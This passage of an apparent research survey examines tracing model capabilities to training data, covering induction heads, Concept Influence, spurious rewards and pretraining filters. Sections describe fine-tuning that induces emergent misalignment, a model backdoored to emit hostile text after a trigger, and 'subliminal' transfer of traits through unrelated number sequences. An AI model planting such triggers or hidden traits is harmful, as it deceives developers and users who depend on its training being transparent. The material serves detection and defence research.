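They trained four models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 160 million weights, and saved them often enough to find the short window in which the heads form. They then ranked every training sample in that window, about 0.8 to 1.2 million per model. Finally, they repeated the training with the same settings and data order, but either skipped the highest-ranked samples (at most about 10% of the total) or inserted extra copies of them.

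Skipping these samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Skipping or duplicating the same number of random samples had neither effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads.

A stricter control duplicated samples that matched the influential ones in repeated two- and three-token sequences, source and predictability. This had less effect than duplicating the influential ones, so the ranking depends on more than repetition. In the 14-million-weight model, samples chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others, and they scored about ten times higher for induction heads than for most other heads. The method therefore seems to find text that matters for copying, wherever in the network the copying takes place.

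### Relevant structure without subject knowledge

One of the top samples is an XML file of colour settings, where a long, nearly identical block of encoded characters follows each colour name. Others are LaTeX, PHP code and database rows. One is just the string "Aczg" over and over.

These texts are relevant because of their structure. A model that can copy from earlier in the text will predict the next "Aczg" almost perfectly, so training on this text strongly reinforces the copying that an induction head performs. A search for relevant subject matter would discard all of these texts, since none would help answer a question about the world.

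This stretches the idea of procedural knowledge. A person could learn how to compute a slope from the JavaScript function that Ruis and colleagues found. The repeated string is a case where copying works, but it doesn't describe how to copy. These samples support the claim that influential text holds the knowledge a task needs if that knowledge includes any text that rewards the right operation, but they count against it if the knowledge has to be content that a reader could use.

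The choice of f also makes repetitive text likely to rank highly, since f measures copying in repeated sequences. The retraining results are more informative because the definition of f does not guarantee that such text would change how quickly the heads form in ordinary training.

Chen and colleagues also found that duplicating the samples had little effect on the models' loss on Wikipedia text or their performance on PopQA, a set of factual questions. This fits the view that the samples strengthen copying without teaching facts, although models this small know few facts anyway.

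They applied the same ranking to OLMo-2 models with one billion and seven billion weights, without retraining them. The top samples included alphabetical word lists, lists of television episodes and monthly figures. These samples repeat a template more than they repeat exact strings, which resembles the shift towards abstract matches that Grosse and colleagues saw in larger models.

### Changing the speed of formation

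In the Pythia experiments, the models trained with deleted samples and those trained with duplicated samples eventually reached similar induction scores. The influential samples occurred at a steady rate and were not concentrated around the moment when the heads appeared. Samples from earlier or later in training could replace those in the window. When Chen and colleagues skipped 95% of the samples in the window, the score still rose noticeably.

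They conclude that induction heads develop from the general distribution of text, and that the influential samples mainly affect how quickly the heads form. They also call those samples necessary, but the similar final scores suggest that the samples were necessary only for the heads to form on time. This is a weaker claim than saying the samples were the source of the ability.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used a different method and got a partly different result. They studied a model with three million weights, using a relative of the Bayesian influence functions described earlier to measure how the loss on each token varied with the loss due to changes in a single head. This identified a pattern in the data tied to the induction heads. Giving tokens in that pattern more weight in training made the heads form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented this.

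The length of the intervention may explain the difference. Wang and Murfet set the new weights before training began, while Chen and colleagues changed the data only around the window in which the heads form. A model that later gets the influential text back can catch up. The two studies also used different models and reduced the influence of different amounts of text, so they do not settle whether enough deletion would stop induction heads from forming in larger models.

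### Synthetic text

If structure is what matters, artificial text with the same structure should also work. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest model and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to extract about 900 distinct templates from them. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a program for each template to generate new examples.

The researchers inserted 10,000 to 100,000 of these examples into the training of each model and compared induction scores at the end of the window:

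| Model size | Baseline score | Score with synthetic text | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million weights | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million weights | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million weights | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

All four gains are about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure how far the heads had developed by a certain point, not their final strength. On the largest model, patterns from the smallest model also worked better than the largest model's own patterns, which gave a gain of only 2.6%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same structures matter at every scale. They may be right, but they report only one score per setting and tested only small models.

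In small amounts, synthetic text did better than the real influential samples, but it did worse when the researchers inserted 100,000 examples. They suspect that the templates became too repetitive. Varied vocabulary and syntax therefore seem to help too, even for a head that can copy any token.

### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information or examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers have long suspected that induction heads are important for this ability. Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens. A more negative number means the model benefits more from the preceding text.

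This measure changed along with the induction scores. Deleting the influential samples made in-context learning worse, and duplicating them made it better. The researchers describe this as direct causal evidence for the link but acknowledge that there could be hidden confounders.

Chen and colleagues changed the training text rather than the heads themselves, which introduces an obvious confounder. Repetitive text could also train other parts of the network to use context, and those parts could account for some of the improvement. A 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova, which Chen and colleagues cite, avoids this problem by disabling induction heads in finished models. The models became worse at learning from examples in the prompt. Together, the two results make a reasonable case that the heads contribute, although the loss on a long Wikipedia article is only a rough measure of the ability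 to pick up a new task.

Following a single head can also miss changes in other heads. In the 160-million-weight model, deleting samples weakened some heads and strengthened others, so part of the copying may have moved elsewhere. The formula also counts only a document's direct effect on the chosen head's weights. If a document helped an induction head by improving the previous-token head it depends on, the formula would not count that contribution. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but expected the result to be too noisy to interpret.

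### Tracing a concept

This approach works best when researchers already know which component matters and what it does. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) point out that researchers rarely know this for behaviours such as sycophancy or harmful compliance. They add that a list of influential samples does little to explain what the samples have in common.

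Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid the need for a known circuit by using a direction in the model's activations. Earlier research had found directions that track character traits, including one for "evil" and one for sycophancy. If v is such a direction and a(x) is the activation at one layer on text x, the strength of the concept is their dot product:

f(x) = v · a(x)

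Their method, Concept Influence, puts this f into the influence formula. The score estimates how much a training example strengthens the concept when the model processes x, rather than how much it raises the probability of the exact words in x. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they do not restrict the calculation to one small component, because weights in many layers can affect the activation.

They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Their four datasets contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the examples, and retrained on selected parts of the data. A language model then scored the results for each trait from 0 to 100.

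Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the traits. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions for all datasets and traits, though they claim only comparable performance in their summary of the results.

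Kowal and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. The projection difference is the dot product of v with the change in activation between the model's own answer and the training answer. The vector filter uses only the activation on the training answer. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and 1,170 for Concept Influence. They derive both methods as approximations to Concept Influence, but the derivation replaces large matrices with the identity, so the scores may not be close to those from Concept Influence.

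The simpler methods worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions. The projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on two datasets. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths solutions, where the connection to "evil" is far from obvious.

The simplest method, the vector filter, worked best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, a few percent of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score on a test of conversation skills from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest also produced a conversation score of 67, but with an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest selections and better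 on larger ones.

### Whether concept scores find more relevant text

One of Kowal and colleagues' examples suggests that they do. The query was a fine-tuned model's advice on violent revenge, which also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The researchers grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and food under ordinary influence functions, while those under Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and mostly came from the harmful half of the data.

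The top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times higher under Concept Influence. That ratio means little because one method measures a change in loss and the other a change in activation, which have different units.

Concept Influence had a narrower advantage in a more systematic check. When the researchers removed groups of examples in order of influence, it identified more of the harmful ones only after they had removed about half of the dataset. It had no clear lead at the top of the ranking, which is the part people usually read.

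The comparison is also partly circular. The researchers chose a direction for "evil" in advance, so a method that follows it should find text that seems evil. Ordinary influence functions estimate what made the whole answer likely, and legal text could easily have contributed to an answer that mentions speech laws. Concept Influence may therefore find more relevant text mainly because it targets something more specific.

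Kowal and colleagues ran one test with a known source. They fine-tuned a model with 33 million weights to produce hostile text after a trigger. Without using any knowledge of the trigger, they then found features that were new in the fine-tuned model. By ranking the training examples by influence on these features, they could find the ones with the trigger very reliably, with a score of 0.946 on a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1. However, this was an easy case because the hostile examples were very distinctive.

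Habibi and colleagues used 75 sparse-autoencoder features to fit a simple linear model of how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to refuse a request. They then measured how one training step on each of 200 examples changed the linear model's coefficients. Retraining without examples that mostly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all the examples. But the linear model describes refusal only roughly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

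### How often names appear and how the model stores facts

Other researchers connect training text to components by counting, without ranking any documents. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked when a model handles a whole class of facts in one simple way. For a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the internal state at the subject's name in a middle layer, and let o be the final state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They looked for a single matrix W and vector b for each relation such that

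o ≈ W s + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples, then used them to edit a subject's state so that the answer should change, for instance from "trumpet" to "guitar". The share of edits that worked is the relation's causality score, which measures whether the linear formula captures something the model uses.

They compared these scores with how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in the training text. For two OLMo models, they could count these co-occurrences exactly at eight points in training. The scores correlated more strongly with co-occurrence (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Causality scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held however early or late in training a relation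 reached that count.

This links an internal mechanism to text that names both entities, whether or not the text states the fact. The link is only a correlation, because Merullo and colleagues did not change the text and retrain. Relations with frequent pairs, such as those about countries, may also be easier to represent for other reasons. A model also doesn't need this mechanism to answer correctly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given examples, but the causality score was only 44%, and the average star and constellation had appeared together about 21 times.

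They also tried to infer the training text from the model's internal states. A predictor fitted to OLMo estimated how often the objects of facts appeared in GPT-J's training text, and was within a factor of ten 65% of the time. A predictor that used only the model's answers and probabilities was that close 42% of the time. The internal measurements were barely better than guessing the average when used to estimate how often two names appeared together. A component can therefore give some indication of how common a name was, but this falls far short of identifying a source.

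### Recall against context

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied what happens when the prompt contradicts the training text. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London," and then asked for the capital. The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often Pythia models gave its true capital. The models were also less likely to repeat the false answer when that city appeared often in the training text.

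In the model with 1.4 billion weights, the researchers found a "memory head" whose output favoured the true capital. When they reversed and shrank its contribution, true answers fell from 43% to 4%, and answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%. After this change, the country's frequency no longer affected the answers.

The effect of frequency could have disappeared simply because true answers had fallen to 4%, which left little room for them to vary. Its disappearance therefore doesn't show that the effect passes through this head. The head's output also mostly favoured words related to geography, and the same change did not work on facts about other subjects, so the head seems to carry a particular kind of fact rather than a general preference for memory over context.

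In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models and found the frequency effect in only 17. It was missing from two of the largest, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These models trained on far more text, so even rare countries may have appeared often enough for the models to learn them well. But the researchers did not have every model's training text and used general word frequencies instead, which may not match the Qwen models' training text. Rewording the question could also shift the share of true answers by up to 95 percentage points, much more than most differences between models.

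### Structure that the text does not show

Influence scores and word counts both start from existing text. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, asked whether a model also represents things that produced its training text but never appear in it. They trained a model with 350 million weights on small programs that move a robot around a grid. Each example included the starting grid, the final grid and the list of moves, but not the robot's position in between.

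They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the robot's intermediate position and direction from the model's activations. A probe's success is hard to interpret, because the activations may contain only the moves, and the probe itself may have learned to compute the position from them.

To separate these possibilities, Jin and Rinard trained another probe on the same activations with different rules, such as "turn right" meaning "turn left". If the probe were applying the rules entirely by itself, both sets should be equally hard to learn. If the probe is more accurate with the true rules, the activations must contain something the model learned from text that followed those rules. This is in effect mediation analysis applied to training, with the model's representations as the path from the rules behind the text to the probe's accuracy.

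Probes were more accurate with the true rules than with alternative rules in all the main tests. For probes with one or two hidden layers, trained and tested on programs of similar lengths, the advantage was about 4 to 15 percentage points. Higher raw accuracy did not always mean a larger advantage. In one comparison, the test with higher raw accuracy (58% against 51%) had the smaller advantage (7 points against 15). The true rules had no clear advantage over alternative rules that swapped only left and right, probably because the resulting positions were too similar.

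The result is good evidence that regularities in training text can shape a model's representations even when no document states them. Searching the training data for the robot's position halfway through a given program would find nothing, so the model has to infer it from the pattern across many examples. However, the probe does not show that the model uses this information when it writes a program. The method also requires researchers to know the rules behind the text and specify a plausible alternative, which is possible for a toy robot but much harder for ordinary language.

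## What tracing can and cannot show about the origin of a capability

A correct influence estimate can show that a document made an answer more likely, but not that the model got the underlying knowledge or skill from that document. Other text might have had the same effect, the model might have learned the same thing later anyway, or the document might only have brought out an ability the model already had.

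### Redundant documents

Suppose 100 documents state a fact, and a model learns it only if its training text includes at least ten of them. The model would still learn the fact if 90 of the documents were removed, but not if 91 were. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives every document an influence of zero, although together they are the model's only source for the fact.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives a different answer. It adds the documents in a random order, records how much each one changes the result when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders:

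Shapley value of z = average over orders of [result with z and the documents before it − result with only the documents before it]

In the example, the model learns the fact as soon as the tenth document is added. Each document is equally likely to be tenth, so each gets a value of 1/100, and the values add up to the effect of the whole group.

The amount of other text also matters. The table shows the effect of one document on the chance that the model learns the fact.

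| Comparison | Effect of one document |
|---|---|
| Full corpus, with and without it | 0 |
| Random half of the corpus, with and without it | Practically 0 |
| Random tenth of the corpus, with and without it | 0.13 |
| Shapley value | 0.01 |

A random half of the training data contains about 50 of the documents, which is far more than enough. Tests that retrain models on random halves, as Park and colleagues did, would therefore also miss the effect. A random tenth contains about ten, so adding one more often changes the outcome.

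None of these figures is the true influence. A publisher who wants to know whether withdrawing a page would change the model needs the first figure, which is zero. The Shapley value is better for dividing a payment, but it depends on what other people publish. If someone copied the fact onto another 100 pages, each original page's share would halve. Calculating exact Shapley values would also require an enormous number of training runs, although *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* cites a 2025 method that works within a single run.

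Influence functions estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' scores, because the formula is a straight-line approximation. In the example, this means adding 100 zeros. On real data, however, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that predicted group effects correlated well with actual ones across many kinds of group, even when the errors were large. Their analysis shows that this need not hold in general. The sums may therefore be good enough to rank two collections of text, but not to measure how much either contributed.

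*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds a term for how a group's members interact. In a test with logistic regression on a small dataset, the resulting estimates correlated better with the results of retraining, especially when more than a third of the data was removed. The added term would not help with the 100 documents. The model's knowledge stays the same until only nine are left, so no calculation based on small changes to the full corpus could detect the drop.

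Whole documents can also be the wrong unit to trace. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes a 2025 experiment by Coalson and others on a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising small clusters of influential tokens during training, about 2% of all tokens, reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Some of that improvement may come from using a penalty instead of deletion, since a penalty trains the model against a token, while deletion only removes it from the data.

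### Delay and loss

Deleting text can delay a capability without preventing it. For instance, induction heads ended up with similar scores whether Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated the most influential samples. Suppose a model learns to add after 10,000 training steps with a set of worksheets in its data and after 15,000 without them. Comparing the two versions at step 12,000 would suggest that the worksheets are the source of the skill, while comparing them at step 20,000 would suggest that the worksheets are irrelevant. Retraining experiments therefore need to measure the capability at several points during training.

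Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, found that training on text without words can give a language model a head start on English. They trained models first on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, and then on English web text. The best results came from strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}".

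A one-billion-parameter model trained first on about 30 million tokens of these brackets reached a given loss on English after 1.10 billion tokens in total, compared with 1.63 billion without the brackets. The brackets were therefore not necessary for reaching that loss, but each bracket token saved about 17 tokens of English.

Tests on a smaller model showed that the structure of the brackets mattered. Training first on random strings was worse than skipping the initial stage. Strings that matched the brackets' frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples, but did not follow their rule, were less useful than the brackets. An equal amount of extra English was also less useful and, unlike the brackets, did not improve the model's accuracy on grammatical minimal pairs.

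Hu and colleagues also found that the model reused parts it had developed for brackets. After the first stage, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. Once the model had trained on English, keeping only these heads gave better predictions of English than keeping a random half. Mediation analysis of the finished model might show that some of these heads matter for grammar, but it would not reveal that they first developed during training on brackets.

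### Whether the head start lasts

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used data even less like language. It came from grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights determined how each cell changed in response to its neighbours. Every sequence had its own network, so the language model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. Before switching to ordinary text, the researchers reset the layers that represent individual tokens, so no association between particular tokens could carry over directly.

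Starting with 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on later text by around 4% to 6% in the main comparisons. The models also reached the ordinary models' final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast, and did better than models that started with 1.6 billion tokens of English web text. For a model with three billion weights, the improvement in perplexity lasted through 98 billion tokens of training. The share of maths word problems solved with 32 attempts at each rose much less, from 36.6% to 37.9%.

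In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences that add items to a stack and remove the most recent one, ending with a list of what remains. These sequences made up about 1% of the training tokens. After ordinary pretraining and some fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 3.9 points higher than it did without them on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several dependent steps, but its perplexity on ordinary text was no better.

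Models trained first on a queue, which removes the oldest item rather than the newest as a stack does, did worse than models with no initial stage. Mixing the stack exercises into the ordinary text was far less effective than putting them first, and adding them after pretraining had no benefit.

That last result is a problem for influence scores computed on a finished model. The scores for the stack exercises would probably be close to zero, yet a model trained without them would answer fewer questions correctly.

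The advantage may not be permanent. The models had only 135 million and 360 million weights, and for the larger one the benefit had already disappeared on one of the three question sets. A bigger model with more training might learn to follow several steps from ordinary text alone, in which case the stack exercises would have affected only the speed of learning.

### Supplying an ability and bringing it out

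Developers train language models in stages, and an ability learned in one stage may not become visible until a later one. Experiments with reinforcement learning can test for this. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each answer a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce the rewarded answers. If the model also improves when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right, the rewards cannot have taught it how to solve the problems.

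In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Answers that received a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
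| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

The effect depended heavily on the model. Rewards unrelated to correctness mostly failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency, acquired in pretraining, to write Python code as part of its reasoning without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. After training with the uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. The researchers suggest that clipping, a limit on how far each update can move the model, favours answers the model was already likely to give.

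The switch to code cannot explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code to 90% would have increased the overall score to only 57.6%, and raising it to 100% would have increased the score to 60.9%. The model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%, so its accuracy must also have improved on answers with code, answers without code, or both.

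The size of the gain is also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this and similar papers understated the original models' scores. According to Graphcore Research's summary of the debate, *Spurious Rewards*, the starting score should have been about 64.3%. If the figures are comparable, random rewards added only 6.5 points, and much of the reported gain came from getting the model to respond properly to the prompt.

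Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on new problems only correct rewards improved the model consistently. The original results also support this explanation. On the 2025 AIME competition, held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in which the training seems to activate memorised answers.

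Memorisation does not fully explain why training with random rewards improves models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains for models outside the Qwen family and argues that clipping is too weak to explain them. It attributes the gains to the strength of the original model, because a model that is usually right will receive most of its random rewards for correct answers.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid leaked test questions. They applied the same reinforcement learning to versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its training. For the version trained on 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a percentage point on average. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% to an average of 82%,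 while random rewards added only 4.3 points. After another five billion tokens, from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text, random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

The 26.8-point gain came mostly from four of the eight runs and was the best result among twelve versions from that stage. The other versions' averages went as low as −11.8 points, and only three of the twelve gained more than ten points. Random rewards can therefore bring out an ability, but not reliably.

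A further experiment compared the version from the end of pretraining with the one from five billion tokens later. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7, nearly five times as much. Since both trained on identical answers, the difference came from something in the later model's weights, not from the strength of the model that wrote the answers.

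The training material did not have to include a maths problem to improve accuracy. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. An attribution method limited to this training stage might correctly identify the prompts with the instruction as influential, even though they don't teach arithmetic.

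Reinforcement learning can teach a model something. Correct rewards carry information, and training with them turned a model that solved almost none of the problems into one that solved most of them. The same rewards barely improved the version with little pretraining. Both stages were necessary, so the apparent source of the capability depends on which stage the researcher holds fixed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

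Subliminal learning is perhaps the clearest case of training data influencing a model's behaviour without being visibly relevant to it. Cloud and others, who first reported it in 2025, instructed a language model (the teacher) to have a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model (the student) on the numbers. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

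Cloud and others proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version goes as follows. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how strongly each output on the number prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If a student with the original weights takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights move by

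step = η Jᵀ J Δ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖²

This can never be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. The argument holds only if the two models start from the same weights, because otherwise the student's J is different. It does not determine how large the effect on the trait will be.

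Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can occur between models with different starting points. Cloud and others had earlier found no such transfer, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from ordinary models. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical increase in those cases.

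| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
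| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these results were well above chance, but a common starting point makes a large difference. The figures in the last column exclude the students that did not beat the controls, so the average effect between different models is smaller than those figures. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training on numbers that the students became worse at ordinary language.

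The signal is sometimes less hidden than the name suggests. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia models, these sequences retained 40% to 92% of the effect. A reader would see nothing about animals in them, but a statistical comparison with an ordinary model's numbers could reveal a difference. In OLMo models, the sequences retained only 5% to 36%, so more of their signal depends on order or context. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

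The transferred trait can also be less specific than the original. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student often became more likely to name related colours too.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, transmitted animal preferences through seven further kinds of unrelated task. To find the preference in the students' weights, they fine-tuned the same original model on each of one teacher's datasets and recorded how its weights changed. Skills needed for a task should change the weights by different amounts from one dataset to another, while the teacher's trait should change them in much the same way each time. They could identify the preferred animal from the most consistent change, without prior information about it.

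In these experiments, a ranking that placed lists of numbers among the proponents of "owl" would be correct, and a search for text about owls would find nothing. The same list affects one model much more than another, so its relevance depends on the model as well as the text. The preference originated in the instruction to the teacher rather than in the list. However, these studies mainly concern simple preferences, and they do not show that a model could learn a body of facts or a difficult skill from unrelated text.

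### Removing a whole subject

Some knowledge does seem to come from the text you would expect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from a corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

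The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of this knowledge that required them to judge each possible answer separately. They did about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data in tests of unrelated subjects, common sense and reading. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, so a shorter training run does not explain the difference.

A low score could still mean that a model had the knowledge but failed to express it. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text from the removed subject. The models remained substantially resistant to recovering the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps, which would be surprising if the knowledge had only been hidden. A method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model, by contrast, quickly lost its effect under fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia text.

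The filtered models could also answer questions when they had a passage containing the answer. They had therefore kept the ability to read and use information about biology but lacked the information itself.

This result is much clearer than those of most attempts to delete individual facts, many of which survived in the experiments described earlier. The difference is probably due to the breadth of the filter, which removed much of the surrounding subject along with statements of the facts, so the models had little left to infer the answers from. Specialised facts also have fewer alternative sources than general skills. Text that teaches subtraction is almost everywhere, so removing 8% of a corpus would be unlikely to prevent a model from learning to subtract.

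A broad filter cannot identify which documents supplied the knowledge. The word list was deliberately too broad, and most of the text it removed may not have been needed for that knowledge. Test scores can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so they also used a version that left out questions other models could guess from the options alone.

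They also tried to teach the models false information about the subject, which often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, the false text improved the scores without containing the correct knowledge.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
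|---|---|---|
| A word-for-word match in the corpus | The wording was available during training | Whether it affected the answer |
| An influence ranking | Some of the searched documents probably changed the answer's probability | Whether the model needed them |
| Retraining without a group of documents | The group mattered under those training conditions | Which members mattered, and whether the model would have caught up |
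| Causal mediation | A component carries information that affects the answer | Which training text shaped the component |

Text matching needs the fewest assumptions. OLMoTrace, a tool released in 2025 for the OLMo models, searches trillions of training tokens for exact matches to parts of a model's output. A match for a long, unusual sentence is good evidence that the model memorised it from some copy. A match for "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is much weaker evidence, because many pages state it. The absence of a match is also weak evidence, since the model may have learned from a paraphrase or text in another language.

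An influence ranking can find sources that no text search would, such as the lists of numbers in subliminal learning. But it covers only the documents the researcher searches, as with Ruis and colleagues' sample, and it depends on when in training the researcher computes it. A high rank is a good reason to test a document, but it does not show that the model would lack the capability without that document.

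Retraining without a group of documents can justify that statement about the group if the model still lacks the capability after substantial further training and removing other text has no similar effect. The experiment on dangerous biology comes closest to meeting these conditions because it included tests of other subjects and a long attempt to restore the missing knowledge. Its conclusion still applies only to the whole filtered collection and to models of that size.

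Mediation can add information about how a model uses what it learned, such as whether a component that formed on one kind of text also affects answers about another.

In November 2026, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argued for judging attribution by whether it improves decisions about training data. A ranking of documents applies only to the training run it came from, so the paper recommends finding a property that influential documents share, turning it into a rule for selecting text, and testing the rule on a new corpus. The rule should beat simpler methods, such as choosing text by its perplexity, with the same total computation, including the computation used to discover the rule. By the paper's own criterion, its position is wrong if rules found through attribution cannot do this.

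The paper reports no experiments of its own, so nobody yet knows whether attribution would meet the proposed standard. An advantage of this standard is that it does not depend on how a researcher defines relevant text.

However, better training decisions would not show where an existing capability came from. As the paper acknowledges, a change to the data can work even if the explanation that motivated it is wrong. A developer choosing text for the next model can use a rule without knowing why it works, but a publisher who wants to know whether an article contributed to an answer needs evidence about the model that produced the answer.
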